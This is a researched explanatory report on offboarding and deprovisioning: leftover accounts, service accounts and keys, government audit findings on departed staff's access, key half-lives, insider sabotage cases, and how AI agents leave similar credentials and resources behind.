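# What employee offboarding and orphaned cloud resources predict about cleaning up after AI agents

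## What is left behind when a person leaves or a project ends?

Offboarding is the process of ending the role of a person, program or AI agent in an organisation, including handing over its work. The technical part is deprovisioning, which means removing accounts, permissions and resources. A leftover is anything that stays in place after it is no longer needed, such as an account, a password, a running program, a server or a database record. Leftovers have long been a nuisance in computing, because an old key still gives access to whoever holds it and an old server still costs money. AI agents are a newer source. An agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and other systems, so it picks up much the same things an employee does.

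Most of the difficulty already shows up in one ordinary departure.

### One engineer's last day

Suppose an engineer, Ruth, is leaving an online furniture shop. Her main project was a program that copies the day's orders into a reporting database every night, so the finance team has fresh figures in the morning. She also built a small website for a spring sale that ended long ago. On her last Friday she hands in her laptop, and at five o'clock an administrator disables her login. The following things still exist, either in her name or because she made them.

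| Item | What it is | After the administrator disables her login |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Her account in the company's central directory, which she uses to sign in to most other systems | Stops working |
| Email | Her mailbox and its contents | She can't open it, but the messages stay |
| Application permissions | Her rights inside particular programs, such as approving refunds in the order system | Useless where the program relies on the central login, once open sessions end; still good where the program has its own password |
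| Access keys | Long strings of characters that let a script use cloud services without anyone typing a password; Ruth pasted two into her scripts | Keep working |
| Service account | An account used by a program and not by a person; her nightly program signs in to the database with one | Keeps working |
| Scheduled job | A command that a system runs by itself at set times, often called a cron job on Unix systems; hers starts the copying at 2 a.m. | Depends on whose account it runs under |
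| Two cloud servers | Rented computers, one for the nightly copy and one for the sale website | Keep running, and the bills keep coming |
| Web address | A public record that directs visitors for the spring sale to the second server | Stays |

A credential is anything that proves a right to access, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Ruth had many, and the administrator has dealt with one so far.

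Even that one takes a while to stop working, as Microsoft explains in its instructions for revoking a user's access in Entra ID, a widely used central directory. When someone signs in, the directory issues an access token, a pass that lasts an hour by default, and a refresh token, which the application can trade for a new pass when the old one expires. An administrator can disable the account and revoke the refresh tokens, which makes them invalid and prevents the application from getting new passes, but a pass already issued can work until it expires. Many websites instead issue their own session cookie after sign-in, which the directory can't directly cancel. If Ruth left the order system open in a browser at home, she may stay signed in until that system ends the session.

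In Amazon's cloud, a user's access keys are separate from their password. AWS's *Remove or deactivate an IAM user* instructs administrators who work from the command line to delete each of these individually, along with any certificates, SSH keys (used for logging in to remote machines) and code-repository credentials. It also lists what is removed automatically when an administrator deletes a user through the web console: the user's identifier, group memberships, password, sign-in device and permissions written only for that user. The list doesn't include servers, which belong to the company's cloud account even though Ruth started them.

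Some credentials never belonged to the person who leaves. A deploy key, for example, lets a server fetch code from a single repository, where a project's code is stored. The code-hosting company GitHub attaches the key to the repository, not to a person. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that such a key has no expiry date and stays active after its creator has lost access to the repository. The same guide describes "machine users", ordinary GitHub accounts that only a program uses. Service accounts, keys, tokens, bots and other identities that belong to software are called non-human identities.

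The scheduled job is the hardest item to predict. If it runs on a Linux server under Ruth's account, the outcome depends on what the administrator did to the account. Proulx (2021), in *HOWTO Disable Accounts on GNU/Linux Systems*, points out that locking a password doesn't disable the account, since the user may still get in with an SSH key. Setting the account to expire does disable it, and the system then rejects the account's scheduled jobs. But the file that lists those jobs remains, so the system keeps trying to run them and logs a failure each time.

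On GitHub, by contrast, every scheduled workflow has an associated user account, its "actor". According to GitHub, removing that user from the organisation does not stop the workflow, but deactivating the account does. A company that manages its employees' GitHub accounts through its own directory will therefore stop the workflow when it deprovisions the account. If Ruth used a personal account, the workflow carries on with her as its actor. In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for office automation, a workflow can break when its owner leaves because it may depend on connections made through the owner's account, according to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*.

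So disabling one login can stop a job that the finance team needs, or leave an unneeded one running. The outcome depends on a technical choice that Ruth probably made years earlier, without considering what would happen when she left.

### The ordinary sequence

Offboarding starts when someone, usually the manager, tells the personnel office that a person is leaving. UT Southwestern's *Termed Accounts*, a notice to staff at a medical centre in Texas, makes the supervisor or sponsor responsible for entering the departure in the personnel system at least two business days ahead. Every automatic step depends on that entry, so if the supervisor forgets, the downstream software still lists the person as an employee.

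Next, an administrator, or a program that reads the personnel record, disables the central login. Microsoft's instructions also include revoking the person's refresh tokens and disabling their registered devices.

Connected applications are updated next, many of them through a standard protocol called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes SCIM as the way to keep access rights in step with personnel systems as people join, move and leave. Microsoft's provisioning service typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, so a connected application should remove Ruth's access the same evening.

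Someone has to remove accounts by hand in applications that aren't connected to the company directory. Perhaps the marketing team signed up for a survey tool with a company card and gave Ruth a separate password. Disabling her directory account would not close her account in that tool. Microsoft advises identifying such applications beforehand and having the system open a ticket so that whoever runs the application removes the account.

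The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Off-boarding Process* (2024) describes how the US National Archives and Records Administration divides this work among many people. The supervisor files an online form, the personnel office keeps the list of departures, security staff collect identity cards and property officers sign for laptops. Each computer system has its own owner, who must remove the departing person from it. The auditors found that only some of the system owners they surveyed received an automatic notice. Others relied on a report issued every two weeks, and a few got neither, which probably helps explain why some accounts stayed open after their holders had left.

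The next step is to transfer ownership. Ruth's nightly job, service account and servers need a new owner who knows what they do. In Power Automate, an administrator can list every workflow that a given user created and assign a co-owner to each. That takes care of the permissions, but Ruth still has to explain to the new owner before Friday why the job skips the first of the month.

Last, the company decides what data to keep and what to delete. Caution is sensible because many deletions are final. AWS warns that nobody can restore a deleted user or its access keys, and it tells administrators to check the user's recent activity first, in case a person or an application still relies on that access. Proulx saves a copy of the job file before removing it. Remotely wiping a laptop, by contrast, can be delayed, because the laptop receives the command only when it connects to the internet, and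 its files stay readable until then.

### Why a new role or a finished project is easier to miss

An employee's departure is at least a clear event. It has a date, the payroll changes, and almost every permission the person held should be removed. Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) groups departures with arrivals and role changes, and describes a "joiners, leavers and movers process" as the typical way to manage granting and revoking access.

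Old access is harder to clean up when people change role than when they leave. Suppose Ruth had moved to the warehouse software team instead of leaving. Her login would have to stay on. She would need new permissions on Monday and would complain if they were missing, but nobody would complain that she still had the old ones. She might even need them for some weeks, because her former colleagues would keep ringing her about the nightly job. Microsoft's description of automated workflows for joiners, movers and leavers says that a move "might require more access", and mentions removal only for leavers. *Access control*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to remove leavers' rights promptly, but to review and adjust the rights of people who change role. Reviewing takes judgement about each permission, so it is much harder to automate than removal.

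The National Archives auditors found that staff at one of the agency's records centres moved between teams so often that supervisors did not always start the required procedure. An official there suggested that the procedure might not suit that kind of workplace. Elsewhere in the agency, the procedure was started for an employee who had been placed in the wrong organisation by clerical error. System owners will not learn to trust a signal that is sent for trivial moves but not for real ones.

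The end of a project is even easier to miss than a person's departure, because the personnel system doesn't record projects. Microsoft's guidance on service accounts lists the events that should lead to removal: the script or application is retired, one of its functions is retired, another account replaces this one, or the credentials have expired and nobody has complained. None of these involves a person leaving, and someone has to notice each of them. That is why the guidance also calls for recording an owner, a purpose and an expected lifetime before anyone creates the account. One-off jobs are especially easy to forget. *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* (Glozshtein, 2024) gives the example of an application that a company connects for a single data migration and never disconnects. Glozshtein works for a firm that sells tools for finding such things, but the example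 is plausible because nobody has a reason to open the application again once the data has moved.

### Leftover, orphan and dormant

People use these three words loosely, but the differences matter to anyone deciding what to delete. We can illustrate them with the furniture shop three months after Ruth left.

The spring sale server is a leftover because the sale is over and nobody needs the machine. But it does have an owner, Ruth's old manager Malcolm, who took it over on her last day, sees it on the bill every month and means to switch it off.

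An orphan is a leftover, or something still in use, that no current person is responsible for. The nightly job is an orphan that is still in use. Finance reads its output every morning without knowing where the figures come from, and if the job fails, nobody will know how to repair it. It needs an owner, and deleting it would be a mistake.

Malcolm's team also keeps an emergency account in case the central directory fails. Nobody has signed in with it for a year, so it is dormant, meaning that it is still enabled but has not been used for a stated period. Malcolm is responsible for it and the company wants it, so it is neither an orphan nor a leftover.

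The web address for the sale is both, since no one needs it and no one is looking after it. Once Malcolm switches off the server, the address also becomes a dangling record, which is an internet address record that still points to a resource its owner has given up.

A search for unused accounts would flag the emergency account but miss the nightly job's service account, which signs in at 2 a.m. Activity is poor evidence of need, since the job would keep producing the report even if finance stopped reading it.

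Other writers define "orphaned" differently. Glozshtein uses it for an identity that is out of use but still enabled, which this report would call a dormant leftover. Microsoft uses it for accounts that exist in one application but have no matching identity in the central directory. Its Power Automate guidance uses it for a workflow without a valid owner, which is closest to the meaning here. Two counts of "orphaned accounts" may therefore measure different things.

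### The same work, done by an AI agent

Now let an AI agent do Ruth's job. Malcolm asks it to get each day's orders into the finance database and to put up a website for the autumn sale. He approves its access to the systems involved. That is delegation, the passing of some of one's authority to another account, program or agent. By the end of the afternoon the agent reports that both things work. Here is what it could leave:

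- its own identity in the company directory, or, if nobody created one, a connection that runs on Malcolm's login
- tokens for each application that Malcolm approved
- access keys inside the scripts it wrote
- a service account for the database, and the 2 a.m. job that uses it
- two cloud servers and a web address
- stored notes from its work, and any further agents it started, with whatever access they received

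Most of this was already on Ruth's list, but the last item is new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations register an agent's memory stores and its right to create sub-agents, along with its owner and permitted tools.

Unlike an employee, an agent has no set last day. The 2026 paper describes revocation for agents as more difficult than human offboarding and lists many possible triggers: the task finishes, someone cancels the workflow, a tool becomes unavailable, the underlying model or its instructions change, a credential leaks, or the agent's pattern of calls looks abnormal. No personnel office records any of these events. The paper also proposes four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that its authority can be withdrawn without erasing the record of what it did.

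*Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that revoking a retired agent's current credentials is not enough, and that its identity should be formally deleted across every connected system. It cites experimental work on extending SCIM to do this. Existing products don't always go that far. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an identity system for agents, an agent can have a user account as well as an identity. When an administrator deletes the identity, the user account stays in the directory. It can no longer sign in, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, and someone has to remove it by hand. Deleting the identity also doesn't by itself switch off what the agent started, including the servers and the nightly job.

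The agent's human sponsor can leave too. Microsoft offers an automated task that transfers the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager when this happens. At the furniture shop, the new sponsor would be Malcolm's boss, who may not know about the autumn sale.

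## How often do departed employees keep their access?

The login is the easiest item on Ruth's list to count. An auditor compares the date each person left, according to the personnel office, with the date an administrator disabled their account. Inspectors general, the independent auditors attached to US government agencies, have published the results of several such comparisons. Private companies have little reason to publish theirs, so the best evidence comes from government, and mostly from one department.

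The largest recent figure covers employees who had not yet officially left. The inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, found that about 17,000 of nearly 21,500 employees on administrative leave could still use the agency's network in June 2025. More than 14,000 could still open at least one sensitive system, with no business reason to do so. The employees on leave had accepted an offer to resign in return for months of paid leave. Their official last day was typically September 30, 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), a review by congressional auditors.

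GAO lists the slow removal of these employees' network access as a deficiency, which seems fair because people who have stopped work for good don't need taxpayers' files. But a change in the personnel record normally triggers the removal, and these employees were all still on the payroll. The figure therefore reflects how the IRS handled an unusual kind of leave. We need audits of people whose employment had ended to learn how many former employees keep their access.

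### The Homeland Security audits

Since 2022, the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has published audits of departed staff's accounts at four of the department's large agencies. The most detailed is *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022). U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for residence and citizenship and holds a great deal of personal data. Department policy calls for removing access immediately when someone leaves, and USCIS aims to disable it within 24 hours. The auditors took a statistical sample of people who left in the 2021 fiscal year and checked how long each could still get into the network.

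Two 2023 audits, of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), applied a stricter test by counting every account that stayed active beyond the person's last workday. DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) explains the test used at FEMA. HSToday, a homeland security news site, gives the number of late accounts at FEMA, from which the sample size can be calculated. Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* reports the ICE results.

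The newest audit covers Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, reports separate results for employees and contractors, and says only that access should be removed "promptly". The inspector general has also audited identity cards, whose chips give holders access to secure areas and computer systems. The department's deadline for revoking a leaver's card is 18 hours, according to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*.

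| Audit | Who or what the auditors checked | Deadline | Missed the deadline | Lasted much longer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS, 2022 | 297 leavers | 24 hours | 98 (33%) | 48 (16%), for at least 22 days | DHS OIG |
| FEMA, 2023 | About 350 leavers' accounts | Last workday | 263 (75%) | – | DHS OIG, HSToday |
| ICE, 2023 | 190 leavers | Last workday | 159 (84%) | 25 (13%), for at least 45 days | Nextgov |
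| CBP, 2026 | Samples of employees and contractors | "Promptly" | 20% of employees, 15% of contractors | – | Jamison |
| Identity cards, 2023 | 137,375 cardholders who left in fiscal years 2018 to 2021 | 18 hours | 22% revoked late, and a further 27% perhaps never | The same 27% | FEDagent |

ICE's record looks very poor here and CBP's looks tolerable, but part of the gap probably comes from differences in their deadlines. An administrator who closed an account the morning after someone left would have missed ICE's deadline but met USCIS's.

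The table also covers only a person's own account or card. It would not include Ruth's access keys or the service account her nightly job uses. The same auditors did, however, find service accounts at USCIS whose passwords nobody had changed for more than five years.

The identity cards are by far the largest group, but their count is the least certain. If 27% of the cards were never revoked, about 37,000 people who had left still had working cards, which can stay active for up to six years. DHS's records were incomplete, so the auditors could say only that it "may" not have revoked them. DHS disputed the exact numbers but accepted that it had missed thousands of cards. An active card might still open a door, though it is probably of little use on a network where the holder's account is closed.

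People who changed jobs inside an agency are harder to measure, for the same reasons that Ruth's imagined move to the warehouse team was awkward. DHS OIG identified 864 people who moved between USCIS offices in fiscal year 2021 without anyone formally checking that their access still suited their new job. HSToday reports that FEMA had 2,797 such people over about 16 months and could not show that it had removed the access they no longer needed. Both numbers count people whose access nobody checked, so some of them may have had the right permissions.

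Unlike the other audits, the one at CBP calculated a rate, finding that 17% of transferred employees kept access they no longer needed. That is close to the 20% for employees who left, but the consequences differ. Many agencies automatically disable accounts that go unused, but transferred employees keep signing in, so inactivity rules don't remove their old permissions.

### How long the access lasts

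An account that stayed open for one extra hour adds as much to a count of missed deadlines as one that stayed open for a year. The USCIS and ICE audits are more useful than the others because each gives a count at two points in time, which lets us work out how the share of departed employees who still have access falls over time.

If 100 people left USCIS on the same Friday, about 33 could still get into the network a day after the end of work, and about 16 could three weeks later. So roughly half of the accounts that missed the deadline would close within three weeks. USCIS also automatically disables any account after 30 days without a sign-in, so most of the last 16 should have closed about a week after that, provided nobody was using them.

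At ICE, 84% of departed employees still had access after their last day, and 13% still had it on day 45. Within about six weeks, ICE had closed 134 of the 159 accounts that were still open after an employee's last day.

These figures (84% just after the last day, 33% a day later, 16% at three weeks and 13% at six weeks) should not be joined into a single curve, because the two agencies have different procedures and nobody knows what share ICE had closed after 24 hours. At both agencies, most late removals were short delays, but a minority of accounts stayed open for weeks. If we treat both groups as simple random samples, each figure has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the difference between 16% and 13% could easily be chance. A fair working estimate is that between one in eight and one in six leavers at these two agencies kept their access for weeks.

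FEMA's numbers are consistent with this pattern, though they don't include dates. The agency's rules required supervisors to schedule account closures, but automatic backup controls closed 214 of the 263 late accounts instead. These controls act when something else about the person changes, such as their pay status or identity card.

The 25 long-lasting ICE accounts are more worrying. ICE had a script that was supposed to disable any account after 45 days without a sign-in, but according to Nextgov, it had not disabled these. The script may have failed, or a person or program may still have been signing in, which would have restarted the count each time. An inactivity limit works well for forgotten accounts, but it works poorly when a former employee is still using the account.

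The auditors could also have measured the share of former workers who still have access on a given day, however long ago they left. That share is usually much smaller, because the short delays in removing access have ended by then. An audit described by The Washington Times (2024) comes close to measuring this. In April 2023 the IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active, but about 10% of them had finished their contracts. Among those roughly 1,850 people, the auditors found 13 who still had network access, or less than 1%. Twelve of the 13 could reach sensitive taxpayer files. The number with access may be higher than 13, because in nearly 300 cases the auditors could not establish what access a former contractor still had.

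So rates of 1% and 84% can both be correct. Ruth's employer would need a count like the one auditors made at ICE to learn whether it closes accounts on time, and something closer to the contractor count to learn how many former employees could still sign in.

### Why the audits don't show a trend

The table's figures of 84% in 2023 and 20% in 2026 don't show that the department has improved, because they come from different agencies with different deadlines. In this series, the auditors have measured each agency's leavers only once, so the table can't show whether CBP's rate has changed since 2023.

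The first three audits are also close together in time. DHS OIG (2024), which summarises the findings from USCIS, FEMA and ICE, presents them as about a year's work. They are better read as evidence about one department over a short period than as a trend. To find out whether ICE has improved, someone would have to draw a new sample there and apply the same cut-off.

The rates may have improved since the audits, but the evidence is mixed. All the agencies accepted the auditors' recommendations, but 24 of the 27 made in the first three audits were still open in January 2024, according to HSToday. CBP had begun repairs before its audit came out, and FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that it set an end-of-August deadline for several of them, including new ways to remove departed contractors from its directories. Completing the repairs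 would not by itself show that fewer departed workers keep their access.

Identity cards are the only subject the inspector general has audited repeatedly, in 2007, 2010, 2018 and 2023. Each audit found weaknesses in how the department collected, revoked or destroyed cards, and the 2023 auditors wrote that many of the earlier problems remained. These findings are good evidence that the problem has persisted, but they don't show whether the share of unrevoked cards has gone up or down.

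These rates may not carry over to a small company such as a furniture shop. Federal agencies are large, employ many contractors, and have written deadlines that auditors can hold them to. A small company might do better because the person who disables accounts works in the same room as the person leaving, or it might do worse because it has no list of accounts to disable.

### Surveys by companies that sell a remedy

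Some surveys cover private employers, but they are often published by companies that sell software for managing accounts. Such surveys are much weaker evidence than the audits, and the USCIS audit shows why.

A survey asks managers what happens in their own organisation, but they can describe only the departures they heard about. At USCIS the obvious person to ask would have been the head of the service desk, which disables the accounts. The desk generally acted on time when it received a proper notice, but for 83 of the 98 late accounts the notice was late, wrong or missing. The head of the desk could honestly have said that a leaver's account stays open for "about a day", and that answer would have been wrong for a third of the leavers.

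That error makes things look better than they are, while a sponsor's interests favor making them look worse. A company that sells automatic account removal benefits from an alarming result, and it chooses the questions and decides which answers to put in the press release. The result can mislead without any dishonesty. If companies are asked whether any former employee can still sign in, a firm with one open account and 10,000 leavers must answer yes, and so must a firm where half the leavers have access. This produces a percentage of companies, which readers can easily mistake for a percentage of former employees.

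We can't assume that the two errors cancel out. Surveys can show that managers in private firms recognise the problem, but the rates they report aren't comparable with the 33% from USCIS, because nobody checked the answers against a list of leavers and the dates their accounts closed.

### What former employees have done with their access

An open account does no harm until somebody uses it. Two dismissed employees were prosecuted after using accounts that were still open, and one had kept access for much longer than the other.

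Kandula Nagaraju was on a team of 20 that managed a test system at NCS, an IT company in Singapore. NCS used the system's roughly 180 virtual servers (computers simulated in software) to test new programs before launch. NDTV reports that NCS dismissed him in October 2022 for poor performance and that his employment ended on November 16. According to court documents cited in ACS's *Fired IT worker jailed for deleting servers*, he was "confused and upset" because he thought he had done good work.

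According to Borneo Bulletin (2024), he got into the test system six times with administrator credentials between January 6 and January 17, 2023, and once more on February 23 over a former colleague's Wi-Fi. During these visits he wrote scripts to see whether he could delete servers. On March 18 and 19 he went in 13 times and ran a script that deleted all of them, one by one. NCS lost about S$918,000 (US$678,000). A court sentenced him in June 2024 to two years and eight months in jail, according to ITPro's *A disgruntled ex-employee at a Singaporean IT firm caused carnage*, though NDTV gives the term as two years and six months.

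Four months passed between his last day and the deletion, so this case belongs with the minority of accounts that stay open long after their owners leave. It was also preventable. He had been gone for 51 days before the first of those visits, and a rule like the one at USCIS or ICE would have closed a forgotten personal account by then. But if the whole team shared the administrator login, his colleagues' daily work would have kept it active. NCS would then have had to change the password when he left, because he could still have used the shared login after his own account was disabled.

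Opexus, a software contractor in Washington, served more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On February 18, 2025, it fired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* does not name the company, but Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) does. According to the evidence at Sohaib's trial, the brothers retaliated immediately. They write-protected databases, which prevents other people from changing them, and over several hours deleted about 96 that held US government information.

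Many of the databases held records of public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Others held sensitive investigative files, according to the indictment described in the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Prosecutors also allege that about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm.

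If an auditor had tested the brothers' accounts 24 hours after the meeting, the company might well have passed. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that the deletions began during the call, in which case closing the accounts as soon as the call ended would have been too late. A one-day deadline suits Ruth, who is leaving on good terms and has a job to hand over. The company needs to remove access before or during the call when it dismisses someone by video who can delete customers' data.

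Faster removal would not have stopped everything the brothers did. Some of the harm people associate with departed employees is done by people who are still authorized to sign in. Sohaib looked up a member of the public's password in a government complaints database more than two weeks before the dismissal, while he still worked there, and passed it to his brother. The contractor who stole thousands of wealthy Americans' tax records from the IRS was also still working on an IRS contract at the time.

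NCS and Opexus became public because of the damage, so we can't use them to estimate how often former employees misuse open accounts. A more ordinary example comes from the IRS, where inspectors looked at 52 departing employees who had used their own phones or other devices for work. They found that 23 still had access through them, MeriTalk reports. The inspectors alerted the IRS on October 1, 2025, and it removed access for all 23 the next day. IRS officials provided evidence that none of them had got into the network after leaving.

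MeriTalk describes the 52 as having left between February and July, but all 23 were in the deferred resignation programme, whose members typically stayed on the payroll until September 30. They may therefore have had less time to misuse their access after leaving than it sounds. Misuse is probably uncommon, but 23 people are too few to estimate how uncommon. Even if one in eight such people misused their access, about one in twenty groups of that size would contain no misuse.

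## Why do service accounts and keys outlive the people who created them?

Somebody will eventually close Ruth's login. Even the agencies with the worst audit results closed most leavers' accounts within weeks. But the password for the service account her nightly job uses could still work in ten years.

### How a service account loses its owner

Ruth creates the account because her program has to read the day's orders and write them to the reporting database. She sets the password never to expire, since an expired password would stop the job at 2 a.m., when nobody is awake to fix it. With some cloud services, she wouldn't have to choose a long-lived credential. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study of thousands of the monitoring software company's customers, found that Microsoft's cloud creates long-lived keys by default for its AI services, and that about 97% of the organisations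 using those services keep that default.

The program only needs to read one table and add rows to another. Working out the exact permissions might take Ruth an afternoon, and each one she forgets will cause an error, so she makes the account an administrator of both databases. Excess permissions don't cause errors, so nothing prompts her to remove them later.

Then the password spreads. A colleague building a stock report from the same database pastes Ruth's password into his script because getting a new account would take a week. Someone else posts it in the team chat during an outage.

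GitGuardian, which sells tools that search for "secrets" (keys, passwords and tokens that people have written into code or messages), measured some of this copying in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It analysed data that a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines used in software development. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The victims aren't a random sample, because they had all installed infected software, but the attack didn't cause the copying. In 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025, the secret appeared only outside code, in places such as chat messages, support tickets and shared documents.

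When Ruth leaves, her personnel record prompts an administrator to close her login, but the service account isn't in the record. DZone's *OWASP Top Non-Human Identity Risks* describes general confusion over whether the identity team, the IT department or the security team owns such accounts. At the furniture shop, each could reasonably assume that another owns the account.

A year later, finance buys a new reporting tool and stops reading Ruth's figures. No system records that the account's original purpose has ended. The job still runs every night, and the colleague's stock report still depends on the same password.

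Eventually an administrator comes across the account. He can see that something signs in with it, but he can't tell what would break if he deleted it. Nobody will notice if he deletes it safely, but if he is wrong, the warehouse may lose its stock figures on a Saturday. GitGuardian describes many teams that leave leaked keys in place for the same reason, because they can't replace a key without risking whatever depends on it. So the administrator leaves the account alone, and it keeps full control of two databases with no one responsible for it.

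### How many non-human identities are there?

Published estimates of the number of non-human identities for every human one differ by a factor of ten. CISO2CISO, a site for security managers, repeats an estimate of 10 to 50. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* says the ratio can reach 100 to 1.

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count. The Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* defines non-human identities broadly, including service accounts, keys, bots, automated agents, the tokens that let one application act inside another, and the roles that running programs take on to get their permissions.

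Suppose the furniture shop employs 50 people. It has 25 service accounts, 200 keys and tokens, and 1,500 short-lived identities that its cloud provider issues to running programs. If we count only service accounts, the shop has 0.5 non-human identities per person. Adding the keys and tokens raises the ratio to 4.5, and adding the short-lived identities raises it to 34.5. The ratio changes only because we count different things. Even a single service account with three keys could count as one identity or as four.

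The choice of companies also matters, because firms that sell tools for managing these identities know most about their own customers, who probably have more such identities than other companies do. A statement that the ratio "can" reach 100 to 1 describes an extreme case, which readers may easily mistake for an average.

We can conclude from these ratios only that companies that run a lot of software usually have more non-human identities than employees, probably several times more, once keys and tokens count as identities. We can't use the ratios to measure growth or to estimate how many identities a particular company has. They also don't show how many non-human identities have lost their owner or their purpose. For that we need evidence on what happens to these identities over time.

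### How long leaked keys keep working

The best measurements cover keys published by mistake. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub, where it found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, and tests some of them to see whether they still work. The company sells a remedy, but it tests the keys itself, so its figures are more reliable than survey results.

GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% did in January 2026.

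We can turn these shares into a rough half-life, the time it takes for half of the keys to stop working. If the same fraction of the remaining keys stops working each year, and a share S still works after t years, then:

half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/S)

GitGuardian doesn't give an average starting date, so the table assumes the middle of 2022.

| Period | Length | Share that survived the period | Implied half-life |
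|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to January 2025 | 2.5 years | 70% | 4.9 years |
| Mid-2022 to January 2026 | 3.5 years | 64% | 5.4 years |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 1 year | 91% (64 ÷ 70) | 7.7 years |

The simplest answer, in the middle row, is a little over five years. It changes to 6.2 years if the starting date is the beginning of 2022, or 4.7 years if it is the end of 2022.

But the last row shows that the rate isn't constant, since the keys disappeared more slowly in the most recent year than before. GitGuardian's figures for secrets it found in later years show the same pattern. About 77% of those from 2025 still work, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. If the 2025 keys had been public for about six months on average, nearly a quarter of them stopped working in that time, but the older groups differ from one another by only a few percentage points. Some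 owners seem to act quickly, while most of the others hardly act at all. If the 2022 keys continue to disappear at last year's pace, half will be gone in late 2028, about six years after GitGuardian found them.

At USCIS, by comparison, about half of the accounts that missed the one-day deadline closed within three weeks.

An ordinary company key, like the two in Ruth's scripts, may last even longer than one published in public code. Someone who publishes a key has a strong reason to cancel it, and GitGuardian automatically emails the author when it spots a secret in public code. It sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. Ruth's employer gets no such warning about a key that hasn't leaked.

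However, a company with a security team might cancel keys faster than these figures suggest, because public GitHub is full of students and hobbyists, who may abandon a project without thinking about its keys. The figures also leave out keys that GitGuardian can't test automatically. And a key that still works may be in daily use rather than left over. The half-life therefore measures how slowly people cancel keys even when they have good reason to, which is related to how long unneeded keys survive but isn't the same.

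Datadog's figures cover organisations that pay for monitoring. Datadog recorded the age of the oldest active key in each account that had one. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of accounts with a key more than three years old rose from 20% to 30% among user accounts in Amazon's cloud, and from about 17% to 29% among service accounts in Google's. Among applications registered in Microsoft's Entra directory, the share peaked at about 17% in 2024 and then fell to about 13%.

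We shouldn't calculate a half-life from these shares, because they depend on how many new keys people create as well as how many old ones they delete. Microsoft's lower figure could mean better cleanup, but it could also reflect a rush of new applications, since 66% of the registrations had keys created in the past year. The rise at Amazon and Google is harder to attribute to changes in key creation, because customers would have to be creating fewer keys, and Datadog (2025) gives no sign of that. It reported that 59% of Amazon users had a key more than a year old. The 2026 figure works out at about 57%, so the share of accounts with only recent keys has barely changed while the share with very old ones has grown.

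Datadog describes these long-lived keys as "pervasive, old, and unused", but doesn't publish the share that are unused. Ruth's keys would count as old in three years whether or not anyone still needed the nightly job.

### What the Homeland Security auditors found

An auditor inside an organisation can check whether anyone has recently confirmed that an account is still needed, which Datadog can't tell from a key's age. DHS OIG did this in its 2022 audit of USCIS, where policy calls for every service account to be reviewed each year. Of the 112 accounts that the auditors tested, 84 (three-quarters) had gone more than a year without a review, and 8 of those had gone more than five years. Some of the 84 were no doubt still needed, but nobody had recently confirmed it.

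USCIS ran its annual reviews through a program called myAccess, which could send a supervisor a request to confirm an ordinary user's access but couldn't do this for service accounts. USCIS didn't set up another way to review them.

The department requires staff to change service account passwords every year, but 653 accounts had passwords more than a year old, and 338 of those passwords were more than five years old. USCIS relied on a type of service account that doesn't change its password automatically, although Microsoft offers one that does. Anyone who left during those five years knowing one of the 338 passwords could still have used it if they had a way into the network.

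The auditors also found 738 service accounts that a person could sign in to directly, which violates USCIS policy and makes it hard for the agency to tell who used the account. In addition, 61 people could reset the password of one highly privileged service account, though they had no need to. They had inherited the permission by mistake, and USCIS told the auditors it hadn't known.

FedScoop reports the same kind of mistake at CBP, where all of the agency's network users, more than 76,000 employees, contractors and others, had access to a highly privileged service account. Any of them could have changed other accounts' passwords, altered permissions and security settings, or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. According to Jamison, the auditors also found more than 100 other ways users could give themselves administrator privileges.

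CBP blamed human error and difficulty tracking how access changed over time. It couldn't identify all of its privileged accounts, partly because its access management system didn't cover every application. Fixing the problem seems to have been much easier than finding it. Once CBP knew about the excess permissions, it removed them, and a scan found no other account with the same fault.

The CBP account may well have had an owner and a purpose, so it isn't necessarily an orphan. But it shows why the leaver figures matter. When a former employee's login stays open for three weeks, the danger depends on everything the login can reach, which at an agency like this could include an account with control over many others.

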